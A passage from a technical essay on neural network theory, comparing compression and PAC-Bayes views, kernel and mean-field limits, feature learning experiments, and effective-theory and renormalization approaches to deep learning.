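bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

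They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each saved copy, they estimated the local λ and then reduced the number of levels until the loss rose by 0.5. Copies with a higher λ needed more levels, and the relation was close to a straight line over a large range of training (R² = 0.98). Other forms of compression, such as replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones, also tended to do more harm when λ was higher.

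These results support the claim that networks with a higher estimated λ are harder to compress, but they support the formula less strongly. The formula makes the number of bits proportional to λ, whereas the straight line relates λ to the number of levels, and bits are the logarithm of levels. The formula is also meant for very small ε. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and since λ is at most d/2, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight. That is too little to distinguish even two levels, so the terms the formula leaves out must matter a great deal.

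λ and the required number of levels both rose during training, so part of the correlation may just reflect the progress of training. Urdshals and colleagues warn that estimates of λ depend on the sampler's settings, and that nobody knows the true λ of a large language model. They see the agreement with compressibility partly as a check on the estimates.

### Where the equivalence stops

The identity is exact for log-loss, but users of an image classifier mostly care about its error rate. PAC-Bayes bounds also exist for the error rate, but the distribution that minimizes them weights each θ by the exponential of minus its errors, so the normalizing constant is no longer the probability of the data.

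Log-loss causes a different difficulty because it has no upper limit. A model that gives the correct label a probability near zero has an enormous loss, and the classical PAC-Bayes theorems require a bounded one. Germain and colleagues either exclude such parameters from the prior or assume that large losses are sufficiently rare. The assumption adds a constant to the bound that does not shrink as the data grow, while excluding the parameters leaves a loose bound. For example, if the losses lie between 0 and 4 nats and −ln Z is 0.5 nats per example, the formula above guarantees only that the average true loss is below about 1.6 nats. Ranking priors by the bound gives the same order as ranking them by Z, but the bound is far above −ln Z per example.

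The form of the penalty also matters. In the simplest linear bounds, the penalty is KL(r‖p)/n plus a constant that doesn't shrink as n grows. Germain and colleagues show that dividing by √n instead makes the whole penalty shrink to zero. But the distribution that gives the best bound is then a posterior in which each example has only 1/√n of its normal weight, or a hundredth with 10,000 examples, and the marginal likelihood again no longer appears in the bound.

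David McAllester's bound, which Alquier also describes, has a penalty of about √(KL/2n), which can rank two distributions over networks differently from a penalty of KL/n. For example, with 10,000 examples, one distribution might have a training error of 10% and a KL of 100, and the other 5% and 400. Adding KL/n gives 11% and 9%, which favours the second distribution. Adding √(KL/2n) gives about 17% and 19%, which favours the first. Both bounds can be valid, so they don't contradict each other as guarantees, but a researcher who used them to choose between the two distributions would make opposite choices.

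The identity is algebra and holds for any prior p, even one chosen after looking at the data. In the three-hypothesis example, a prior that puts all its weight on B has a KL of zero and lowers −ln Z from 1.89 to 1. This lower value doesn't give a guarantee about new data, because PAC-Bayes theorems require a prior that does not depend on the sample. The message doesn't get shorter either, because the sender must also tell the receiver which prior to use. Alquier shows that someone who uses the data to pick one of M priors, having given them equal weight beforehand, must add ln M to the KL term. For a thousand priors, that adds only about 7 nats, but ln M grows without bound as M increases, so this correction doesn't cover a free choice among infinitely many priors.

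### Evidence and prediction

Even with a fixed prior and log-loss, a higher marginal likelihood does not have to mean better predictions. Lotfi and colleagues argue that Z measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas generalization depends on how well the posterior predicts data it has not seen. The two come apart because Z is a product of successive predictions:

Z = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

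Each y is one training label. A model with a vague prior predicts the early examples badly, so it gets a low Z even if it learns quickly and predicts the later ones very well.

The two solutions from the free-energy example show how large the effect can be. Going from n to n + 1 examples adds about L + λ/n to F, which is the expected log-loss on the next example. The accurate solution predicts better once 40/n is less than 0.005, which happens at n = 8,000. But the simple solution has the higher posterior probability until n is about 91,000, because F still includes the accurate solution's poor early predictions. Between these two values of n, the simple solution has the higher marginal likelihood but predicts worse.

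Lotfi and colleagues found such failures in practice. Across a set of trained neural architectures, the marginal likelihood could be negatively correlated with generalization, and using it to choose a model's settings led to both underfitting and overfitting. As a partial remedy, they proposed a conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the predictions made after the model has seen part of the data. They accept the formal connection to PAC-Bayes bounds but deny that it justifies choosing models by their marginal likelihood. They seem right, since a model with a lower upper bound on its error can still have a higher error.

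A different failure occurs when every available model is wrong. Grünwald and Roos describe cases, including some ordinary linear regressions, in which Bayesian model selection keeps choosing a poor model even with a lot of data, although a better one is available. Selection by description length fails in the same cases. We should expect this if the two methods are versions of one calculation, and it means that their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

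*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the link between compression and generalization. It uses the prequential code, which needs no prior over weights. The sender and receiver share the images, the architecture and the training procedure. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, encoding each block with a network trained on the earlier ones, and the receiver repeats the training after every block. At the end the receiver has both the labels and the trained network. Yang and colleagues subtract the final network's log-loss on the training labels from the total code length and call the remainder the regret. For a Bayesian learner the prequential code length is exactly −ln Z, because Z is the product of the learner's successive predictions, but this equality does not hold for a network trained by gradient descent.

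Yang and colleagues instead proved an inequality. On average, the regret is at least the description length of the trained weights under the code best suited to the networks this training procedure tends to produce. The proof needs a condition that holds for typical networks that nearly fit their training data. The condition can fail if a network underfits, or if it memorizes so strongly that its weights almost determine the labels. Nobody can check the condition directly for a realistic network.

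In the experiments, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, whether the gap was measured in log-loss or in errors. For an estimate of the information that the weights hold about the data, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.08, respectively. Of 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, three had a negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on any code length. All three had underfitted badly, with a training accuracy below 25%.

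The correlation is partly to be expected, because each new block serves as a test set for the network trained on the earlier blocks. This makes the regret close to a generalization gap measured repeatedly during training. The regret is useful when there are no examples to spare for testing, but the correlation does not show that short descriptions are why networks generalize.

The paper's formal guarantee doesn't show this either, because it is too weak to exclude any level of test error. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on the training set and is wrong on all n test examples. Given those n mistakes, a random split into training and test sets would put all of them in the test set with probability 1/C, where C is the number of possible splits. The bound for deterministic training excludes only outcomes with a probability below δ/(2C), or below an even smaller threshold if the regret is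 positive. It therefore permits a test error of 100%, however short the description. The bound is this weak because of the bits needed to encode the split, and a better proof might avoid the problem.

### Which theories cannot be rivals

When the prior and the data are the same, the length of the Bayesian code is the negative logarithm of the Bayesian evidence, so the two cannot be rivals. The same is true of the Bayesian posterior and the distribution that minimizes Catoni's bound for log-loss, because they are the same distribution.

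Singular learning theory and compression theory are compatible in a more limited way. In both, when the model can represent the truth and there are many examples, having to learn the truth from the data adds λ ln n to the code length, up to smaller terms. A singular learning theorist and a compression theorist could still disagree about the test error of a particular network, because the smaller terms matter there and one of them may be using a different code.

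Kernel, mean-field and implicit-bias theories describe what gradient descent does. The identity is derived without gradient descent, so it gives no reason to think that those theories agree with any of this.

For the same reason, the shared mathematics cannot show that gradient descent carries out a Bayesian calculation. Alquier's formula holds for every distribution r, including the distribution of end points we would get by training a network many times. An algorithm that always returned hypothesis A in the example would have a total of 3 + ln 2 ≈ 3.69 nats, nearly twice the minimum, and the formula would still be true of it. The extra term KL(r‖q) measures how far the end points of training are from the posterior. Levine cites work by Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan and Håvard Rue that derives SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule, which is some reason to expect a resemblance, but only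 experiments that compare training runs with the posterior can show how close it is. The Pythia experiments don't make that comparison, because they measured λ only at the solutions training reached and not at others it could have reached.

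## The view that the theories hold in different regimes

Theorists usually reconcile kernel theory with mean-field theory by saying that each holds in its own regime. Huang and Deng, for example, call the kernel and mean-field regimes "two complementary descriptions" that arise from infinite width. Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to those of a material under force. A small force deforms the material in proportion to the force and leaves its internal structure unchanged, while a larger force changes the structure. Both descriptions are correct, and an engineer only needs to know which one applies.

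### Counting powers of N

Consider a two-layer network with N neurons:

f(x) = s Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

Here wᵢ is the vector of weights into neuron i, aᵢ is the weight out of it, φ is the fixed nonlinear function and s is the output scale. The weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero and a typical size of 1. Only the dependence on N matters for this argument, so we can ignore constants.

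1. The gradient of the output with respect to wᵢ is s aᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) x, which has size s. With learning rate η, one training step moves each weight by about ηs.
2. This movement changes neuron i's share of the output by about s × ηs. On the training example itself, all N changes push the output the same way, so the output changes by about ηs²N.
3. The loss should fall at a speed that doesn't depend on N. This requires ηs²N to be about 1, so η must be about 1/(s²N).
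4. Substituting this into step 1, each weight moves by about 1/(sN).

| Quantity | s = 1/√N (kernel) | s = 1/N (mean-field) |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | about 1 | about 1/√N |
| Learning rate | about 1 | about N |
| Movement of each weight per step | about 1/√N | about 1 |
| The same, at N = 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

In the kernel column, the output can change even though each neuron moves very little. At N = 10,000, a movement of 0.01 changes each neuron's share of the output by only 0.0001, but gradient descent aligns these changes, so all 10,000 add up to 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and leave about 0.01.

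The tangent kernel multiplied by η is an average over neurons of terms such as aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x) φ′(wᵢ·x′) x·x′. With many neurons, this average hardly depends on the random initialization. Under 1/√N scaling, each term changes by about 1/√N per step, so over any fixed number of steps the change in the kernel vanishes as N grows. Under 1/N scaling, the change in the terms does not shrink as N grows, so computing the kernel at a later step requires tracking the whole distribution of neurons.

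### Why no limit is of both kinds

The same count gives a movement of N^(γ−1) per weight for any scale s = N^(−γ). If γ is between 1/2 and 1, the movement goes to zero and the limit is a kernel limit. If γ = 1, the movement stays at about 1. If γ is greater than 1, either the weights move without bound or, with a smaller learning rate, the output stops changing.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved a much more general result. They considered fully connected networks of any depth, in which each layer's multiplier and initial weights, and the learning rate, scale with their own powers of the width N. They call a scaling stable if the activations and outputs don't blow up, and non-trivial if training changes the function. The powers combine into one number, r, and training changes the features in the last hidden layer by about N^(−r). The network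 learns features if r = 0, and training follows a fixed kernel if r is greater than 0. Since r can't be negative in a stable scaling, every stable, non-trivial limit has either feature learning or a fixed kernel, but not both.

This does not follow from the definitions alone, because "learning features" describes the hidden layer and "following a fixed kernel" describes the output. Both can happen in a network that has no nonlinear function φ and trains only its first layer. The output is linear in the trained weights, so the kernel is constant, but the hidden layer still changes a great deal under 1/N scaling. Yang and Hu therefore assume a particular nonlinear function (tanh or a smooth version of ReLU, the function that sets negative inputs to zero). They also assume that the number of training steps does not grow with the width.

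The classification strictly applies only to limits. At γ = 0.9 the limit is a kernel limit, but with 10,000 neurons each weight still moves by about 0.4 per step, and this would fall to 0.01 only at 10²⁰ neurons. Similarly, Yang and Hu point out that the default scaling in PyTorch, a popular software library, gives a kernel limit at infinite width, although networks of ordinary size with this scaling do learn features.

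### One network in two sequences

The kernel and mean-field theorems are compatible because they describe different sequences of ever wider networks. Li and colleagues state one version of the kernel theorem for a two-layer ReLU network with 1/√N scaling and a fixed dataset. For any tolerance ε, the output of a wide enough network stays within ε of the kernel prediction with high probability, on every input and throughout training.

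Engineers, however, have one network of one width. Suppose it has N = 10,000 and s = 0.01. Since s equals 1/√N, the network belongs to a kernel sequence, but s also equals 100/N, so the network belongs to a mean-field sequence with an output multiplier of 100 too. In both sequences, each of this network's weights moves by about 0.01 per step. A kernel theorist treats this movement as an error that would vanish in a wider network, while a mean-field theorist treats it as a real effect that would remain at any width. If one predicts the network's test error from the fixed kernel and the other from the mean-field equation, their predictions are rivals.

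Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave a criterion that applies to a single network. For squared loss, training stays close to the linear model if

κ = (distance from the initial outputs to the targets) × curvature / slope²

is much smaller than 1. The slope is how fast the outputs change as the weights move, and the curvature is how fast the slope itself changes. For wide two-layer networks, κ is on average at most about 1/√N + 1/(sN), and the second term is the weight movement from the count above. If the initial output is zero, multiplying the output by α divides κ by α. Chizat and colleagues concluded that laziness comes from the scale of the output more than from width, and that almost any model can be made lazy, including a narrow network. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a large κ does not prove that a network learns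 features.

### Tests of the kernel description

Chizat and colleagues then tested whether laziness could explain the success of networks used in practice. They trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with the output multiplied by factors from 1 to 10 million. They subtracted the initial output, so every run started with an output of zero, and divided the loss by the square of the factor. Accuracy dropped substantially as the factor grew, then levelled off as the network became effectively linear.

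A second experiment used a VGG-11 widened by a factor of 8 and a ResNet widened by a factor of 7, to give the linear versions a better chance of matching the standard ones. The linearized VGG-11 classified 61.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 89.7% for the standard one. The linearized ResNet reached 56.7%, compared with 91.0% for the standard one. Two older methods that also use fixed features had reached 82.3% and 84.2%.

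These gaps overstate the weakness of the kernel description. The linearized networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, although a linear model with that many parameters should be able to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues traced this to poor conditioning, which means that training makes almost no progress in some directions. Much of the gap may therefore come from slow training rather than poor features. They noted that another group's linearized network, designed to avoid this problem, had reached 77.4%, which is still well below the standard networks.

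*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by solving the kernel regression exactly. It compares trained networks with the predictions of their tangent kernels as the training set grows. On two kinds of artificial task, where the answer depends on a few hidden directions or combinations of the inputs, networks and kernels did about equally well up to roughly 1,000 examples. Beyond that, the networks' error was lower by orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, the kernel did about as well as a wide ResNet until about 10,000 examples. Whether the kernel description is good enough thus depends on the amount of data as well as the network. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that the ratio of examples to width may be a more basic way to classify networks than whether they are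 lazy or feature-learning.

Pretraining is a more serious problem for the kernel limit. Engineers often train a network on one large task and then reuse its features on another. Yang and Hu proved that in a kernel limit, pretraining is no better than starting from random weights, because the features don't change during training. They also calculated both kinds of limit for Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers, and tested them on analogies such as "man is to woman as what is to queen". The kernel limit's word representations were essentially random. The feature-learning limit did better than the kernel limit and every finite network they tried, and the finite networks approached its performance as they got wider.

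Kernel theory may work better for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, than for pretraining. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and others (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear. The criterion of Chizat and colleagues suggests one reason, which is that a pretrained model's outputs often start close to the targets, making κ small. But the relevant kernel is the one at the pretrained weights, and infinite-width kernel theory can only calculate the one at random weights. The same model could thus need a feature-learning theory for pretraining and a linear one for fine-tuning.

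### Does learning features explain generalization?

Göring and colleagues claim that the strength of feature learning and the quality of the learned features are "fundamentally decoupled". They measured strength by how much the tangent kernel changed during training, and quality by how far the network's test error fell below the kernel's. They argue that it is too simple to say that networks beat their kernels because their features change.

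Göring and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks trained on shuffled labels, as in the random-label experiment. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed about as much with shuffled labels as with true ones. In a fully connected network trained on one of the artificial tasks, the change rose at around 3,000 examples, but only with true labels. This difference disappeared when they multiplied the network's output by 100, although the test error stayed about the same. Measures based on the last hidden layer also did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones.

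The shuffled-label runs show that features can change a lot without becoming useful, so the mean-field regime does not guarantee generalization. The rescaling result is harder for the regimes view to explain, because a larger output should push a network towards the kernel regime and its higher error. A factor of 100 may have been too small to reach that regime, or the change in the kernel may be a poor measure of which regime a network is in. In either case, comparing the kernel's predictions with the network's is a safer test than measuring how much the features or the kernel changed.

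"Fundamentally decoupled" seems too strong, though. The experiments show that the amount of feature change doesn't predict test error in two settings. They don't show that a network could reach the same low error with its features fixed, and on the artificial tasks the kernel with the initial features clearly could not. Some feature change may be necessary on those tasks, even though it isn't sufficient.

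### Tests of the feature-learning limit

If real networks are close to a feature-learning limit, networks of different widths should behave alike. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, using the maximal update parametrization (μP), Yang and Hu's extension of 1/N scaling to deep networks. They trained mostly on fresh data and compared losses, hidden features and predictions on individual test examples across widths.

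The width a network needed to behave almost like much wider ones depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a collection of 5 million images, a width of 128 was enough throughout a full pass through the data. The width needed was about 512 on ImageNet and about 4,000 on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. These are realistic sizes, since the language model GPT-3 had a width of up to 12,288. Vyas and colleagues did not find the same consistency across widths under kernel scaling.

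On the two harder tasks, the agreement broke down later in training, and narrower networks fell behind. Part of the gap came from the random starting weights, and averaging the outputs of many networks removed it. The rest remained: a single wide network did better than an average of many narrow ones. The final losses fitted the formula

loss = C N^(−β) + D

very closely (R² above 0.99), which supports the idea that they approach a limit D. But β differed between tasks and was far from 1, the value that theorists obtain from small corrections to the mean-field limit. The limit may therefore be the right one even though the standard theory of how finite networks approach it fails late in training.

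Convergence was less complete with repeated data. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many passes over 200,000 images, test performance still converged as the networks got wider, but training loss did not, even at the largest widths.

Chan credits mean-field theory with making it possible to reuse a small network's settings on a large one, and this practical success is further evidence for the feature-learning limit. Reusing the learning rate works only if its best value does not depend on width. We should expect this in a feature-learning limit, because all sufficiently wide networks train in nearly the same way once the right power of N has been factored out. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2022 experiment on transformers, the architecture behind language models. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the standard scaling, but stayed nearly constant under μP.

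This is good evidence that μP is the right scaling but weaker evidence that the limit describes trained networks, because two models can share a best learning rate and still differ in what they learn. Simon and colleagues add that the theory does not fully explain why transfer works at the widths people use, which are far smaller than their datasets. Later work suggests that a few statistics converge quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings.

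### What kind of idealization is infinite width?

No real network is infinitely wide, so both limits rest on a false assumption. The philosopher of science John Norton's 2012 distinction between approximations and idealizations helps to show when this matters. For Norton, an approximation is an inexact description of the system we are interested in. An idealization is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. Describing a network's kernel as constant when it changes by 1% is an approximation. An infinitely wide network with an exactly constant kernel is an idealization.

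Norton warned that infinite idealizations can fail in two ways. The limiting system may not exist, or it may exist but have properties that are not the limits of the finite systems' properties. The second failure occurs when a sphere of radius 1 is stretched along one axis into an ever longer ellipsoid. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, but the shape approaches an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, for which the ratio is 2.

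For two-layer networks, both limiting systems exist. In the kernel limit, the system is kernel regression. In the mean-field limit, it is a network defined by a distribution of neurons, as Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2025), in *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks*, set out. They replace the average over M neurons with an average over any probability distribution μ of neurons:

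f(x) = ∫ u(ω) φ(ω, x) dμ(ω)

Here ω is the set of weights into a neuron and u(ω) is the weight out of it. A finite network is the special case in which μ puts equal mass on M points, so the formula is exact for both finite and infinite networks.

For practical architectures, the evidence that a limit exists is experimental. Vyas and colleagues point out that the differences between successive widths could keep shrinking without the results ever converging, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows forever although its terms shrink. The power-law fit matters because it suggests that the losses do converge.

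Norton's second kind of failure can occur when training time grows with width. Yang and Hu mention a toy model in which a large learning rate takes a network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of its width. For any fixed number of steps, a wide enough network stays in the kernel regime. But every finite network leaves it if trained for long enough, and the infinitely wide system never does. Vyas and colleagues limit their conclusions to a fixed training time, whereas developers of large models usually increase width and training time together.

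One way to avoid these problems is to treat the limits only as approximations. Li and colleagues' theorem can be read this way, because it bounds the error of the kernel prediction for finite networks and doesn't require an infinite one to exist. As stated, though, it guarantees only that some width is enough, so engineers can't use it to check whether their own network is wide enough.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

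Simon and colleagues describe a bolder view, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis. They write that many theorists believe most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Similarly, an engineer can calculate how heat spreads through a metal plate by dividing the plate into a grid, and a finer grid gives a smaller error. Width and depth would play the role of the grid. In Norton's terms, this reverses the usual relation, because the finite network approximates the infinite one, instead of the infinite network being a convenient fiction about the finite one.

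The hypothesis implies that finite size typically makes performance worse, and that its advantage is to save data, memory and computation. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that could not be obtained in any other way.

Vyas and colleagues found an exception to the rule that wider networks do better. They trained networks for many passes over 50,000 images, half of which had noisy labels, and averaged the outputs of networks of the same width. Some averages of narrower networks did better on test images than averages of wider ones. They suspect that such exceptions occur only with repeated data. Stopping the wide networks earlier might also have prevented them from fitting the noise, so narrower networks may not have been necessary to get the benefit.

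Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) describe another candidate in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, which studies two-layer networks trained by gradient descent with added noise. ("Mean field" here means treating each neuron as responding to the average of the others, not 1/N scaling.) With 1/√N scaling and infinite width, their theory reduces to kernel regression. At finite width, it predicts that the neurons abruptly align with the task once the dataset is large enough. Finite width thus seems to provide the features that make the network work well, although an infinitely wide network can also learn features if its output is scaled by 1/N.

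A defender of the hypothesis could easily explain away every counterexample this way, particularly since Simon and colleagues say that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise. The words "typically" and "general" also leave room for exceptions. A fair test would specify in advance which adjustments to the wide network count as "another way", such as changes to its output scale, learning rate, stopping time and regularization. If narrow networks still beat much wider ones across many tasks with all of these tuned, the hypothesis would be false.

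## The view that one theory can be derived from another

If real networks are finite approximations to infinite ones, theorists should be able to start from an infinite-width theory and add corrections until it describes a real network. Some hope to connect the theories in this way, by showing that one is a special case of another or a correction to it. The methods come from physics, where such derivations are common.

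### Effective theories and renormalization

An effective theory describes a system at one scale and summarizes the finer detail in a few numbers. For one mole of gas, the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature by PV = RT, where R is a constant. It ignores the forces between molecules, so it is exact only for an extremely thin gas. For a denser gas, physicists add corrections:

PV/RT = 1 + B/V + …

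The number B summarizes how pairs of molecules attract and repel each other. For carbon dioxide at 27 °C, it is about −122 cm³ per mole. A mole of the gas at atmospheric pressure takes up about 24,600 cm³, so the correction is about 0.5%. At 50 times that pressure, the correction is about 25%, and the later terms matter too. The gas condenses at a little below 70 atmospheres, and adding a few more terms to a theory of thin gases doesn't make it a theory of liquids.

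Renormalization turns a fine description into a coarse one in steps. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) explain in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* that each step averages over the smallest-scale variables and then rescales the remaining ones. The new description has the same form as the old one, but its parameters have changed.

In a chain of magnetic atoms that each point up or down, the coupling K measures how strongly neighbours tend to agree. If we average over every second atom, the others form a chain of the same kind, with a coupling K′ given by tanh K′ = (tanh K)². Starting from K = 1, three such steps give 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11, so the atoms look independent from far enough away. K = 0 is a fixed point, because a further step leaves it unchanged. Physicists call a change to the fine description irrelevant if its effect shrinks with every step, and relevant if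 it grows.

### Corrections to the kernel theory

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) derive an effective theory for fully connected networks with L layers of N neurons each. They point out that engineers already know a network's microscopic rules, whereas the existence of molecules was once controversial. The missing step is getting from those rules to the behaviour of the whole network.

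They begin by expanding the trained function around the random starting weights θ₀. In simplified notation, with θ* for the trained weights,

f(x; θ*) = f + (θ* − θ₀) f′ + ½ (θ* − θ₀)² f″ + …

On the right-hand side, f and its derivatives are evaluated at θ₀. The series has infinitely many terms, each term is random because the starting weights are random, and θ* depends on the whole course of training. At infinite width with kernel scaling, only f and f′ matter, they are statistically independent, and θ* has an explicit formula. This zeroth-order theory is kernel theory. In it, the features stay random and the choice of training algorithm doesn't affect the result, unlike what researchers find in real networks with several layers.

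The first correction includes f″ and f‴. The tangent kernel is a product of first derivatives, and f″ gives the rate at which those derivatives change as the weights move. The kernel can therefore adapt to the data, which is how feature learning enters the theory. The result also depends on the training algorithm.

The size of the correction depends on depth as well as width. Before training, the values in the first layer follow a Gaussian distribution exactly. Each later layer adds a deviation of order 1/N, so the total after L layers is of order

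r = L/N.

Later terms in the expansion are of order r², r³ and so on.

| Network | L | N | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow and wide | 4 | 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.000004 |
| Deep and narrow | 60 | 30 | 2 | 4 |

If we ignore the constants in front of each term, the first correction for the shallow network is about 0.2%, and the next is 500 times smaller. For the deep network, each term is larger than the one before, so there is no good place to cut off the series. Roberts and Yaida conclude that such networks behave chaotically and vary too much between random starts to have an effective theory. They estimate an optimal ratio beyond which their theory fails, and show that residual connections, which let signals skip layers, raise that ratio. They say they checked all their formulas numerically, but they do not include the comparisons in the book.

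A drawback of this approach is that the expansion works best when there is the least feature learning to describe. In the shallow network, feature learning is a small correction. If the features changed completely, the later terms would probably matter as much as the first.

Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, extended the calculation to scalings between the kernel and mean-field ones. If p runs from 0 for kernel scaling to 1 for mean-field scaling, the size of the correction becomes

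L/N^(1−p).

With 4 layers of 10,000 neurons, this ratio is 0.0004 at p = 0, 0.04 at p = ½ and 4 at p = 1. At p = 1 it doesn't depend on width, so widening the network doesn't reduce it, and the series cannot be cut off. Yaida notes that for smaller p, even very wide networks can learn features if their depth grows with their width. At p = ½, for example, a network four times as wide needs twice the depth to keep the same ratio.

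### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on mean-field theory, rejects the idea that it is a higher-order correction to kernel theory. He argues that the two theories start from different solutions, and that kernel theorists always expand around a trivial one.

Mean-field equations often have several solutions because they are self-consistent: the population determines how each member behaves, and the members make up the population. In a simple model of a magnet, every atom responds to the average magnetization m of all the others, which requires

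m = tanh(Jm),

where J is the strength of the response. With J = 1.5, one solution is m = 0, and the others are about 0.86 and −0.86. Small corrections around m = 0 describe slight disturbances of an unmagnetized block, and adding more of them never leads to 0.86. On Vaintrob's view, kernel theory is like the solution m = 0, because the neurons stay as random as they were at the start.

In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan illustrate self-consistency with a small experiment. They trained a wide two-layer network on a task with two-dimensional inputs, and the weights of its neurons formed a clover-leaf pattern. They then trained 2,048 new neurons independently, each reacting only to the finished network. Together these neurons reproduced the clover leaf, with a similar loss, so the pattern was self-consistent for this task. When the new neurons reacted to a more kernel-like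 network instead, they did not match it, so that network's population of neurons was not self-consistent for the task.

The choice of starting point matters for generalization. Vaintrob and Greenspan say that correction terms help only where the uncorrected theory already performs well. Suppose the label indicates whether an odd number of −1s appear among 10 particular inputs out of 40, and the learner isn't told which 10. There are about 850 million possible sets of 10. The kernel of a wide, fully connected network treats all the inputs alike, so it can't favour one set over another, and learning with it takes very roughly as many examples as there are sets. A correction that changed its predictions by a few per cent would not make that number practical.

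*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) proves that the mean-field limit does not have this weakness, at least for Bayesian learners. The inputs are strings of d values, each +1 or −1, and the number of layers is fixed. In this setting, an infinitely wide network can learn a family of tasks from a number of examples polynomial in d exactly when a network of polynomial width can compute the answers with small error. The parity task above meets this condition, so an infinitely wide network can learn it from polynomially many examples.

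The proof goes in both directions. To get from a small network to an infinite one, they copy each neuron many times, with a little noise. To go back, they sample a limited number of neurons from the infinite network and show that the sample computes nearly the same function on every input. They measure the difficulty of a task by its reduced entropy,

s = −(1/N) ln(prior probability of an error of at most ε),

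for very large N. The total, Ns, is the KL divergence from the prior, as in the Bayesian identity, which connects mean-field theory to compression theory. A generalization bound based directly on this total would get worse as the network widened. The step back to a small network avoids this.

The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds these solutions. Its bounds also grow very quickly with depth, and *Generalization and infinite width* (Vaintrob, 2026) calls them "horrible" for deep networks. The theorem supports the claim that the mean-field solution is a better starting point than the kernel one, but not that this solution accurately describes the deep networks engineers train.

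### Which theory follows from which

Vaintrob's objection rules out deriving mean-field theory from kernel theory by keeping the scaling fixed and adding more terms. It does not conflict with Yaida's results. Changing p gradually leads from one theory to the other, but the expansion stops working along the way.

The derivation in the opposite direction does work, at least for two-layer networks with squared loss. If we multiply the output of an infinitely wide mean-field network by α, the quantity that Chizat and colleagues use to test for lazy training is at most about 1/α, so a large α gives kernel behaviour. Kernel theory is therefore a special case of mean-field theory. According to Vaintrob and Hänni, part of the mean-field solution resembles kernel theory even at moderate α. The data shape the neurons in a few "active" directions, while the neurons keep their prior randomness in the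 many "lazy" ones.

Theorists can also add finite-width corrections to the mean-field solution, as in *Dynamics of finite width Kernel and prediction fluctuations* (2024). This approach keeps feature learning in the zeroth-order theory, but experiments by Vyas and colleagues suggest that the standard correction fails late in training.

Finite networks can also move from one solution to the other. Vaintrob and Greenspan describe work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Their Bayesian network memorizes its examples in a kernel-like way until the training set contains a certain fraction of all possible sums. It then switches abruptly to a mean-field solution that generalizes. The theory predicts the fraction at which this happens, and the switch is a true phase transition, like the condensation of a gas.

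Vaintrob doesn't expect mean-field theory to cover everything. He calls the division between mean-field and kernel-like phenomena a "false dichotomy", because describing some systems requires both at once. He also expects some procedures in trained networks to depend on one or a few specialized neurons. Mean-field theory would miss these because it treats neurons as a large population of interchangeable units.

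### Three uses of renormalization

Researchers have used renormalization in several ways, and the amount that they have proved differs a great deal between them.

The best-known idea is that a deep network renormalizes its input, with each layer removing some detail. In 2014 Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab derived an exact mapping between Leo Kadanoff's method of renormalization and stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, simple networks that model the probability distribution of their data. Henry Lin and Max Tegmark argued in 2016 that the mapping was invalid and offered a counterexample. Schwab and Mehta replied that Lin and Tegmark had misunderstood Kadanoff's method.

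Even if the mapping is correct, extending it to an image classifier is only an analogy. A physicist decides in advance to keep large-scale structure, whereas a classifier has to keep whatever predicts the label, which may be a fine texture. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add that "scale" has no precise definition for data or networks in general.

Other researchers renormalize a mathematical description of the network. With kernel scaling, an infinitely wide random network is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The kernel divides functions into modes, and a theorist can treat the modes as the scales. If mode k has prior variance vₖ, then learning from n examples with noise σ² recovers a fraction of it equal to about

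vₖ/(vₖ + σ²/n).

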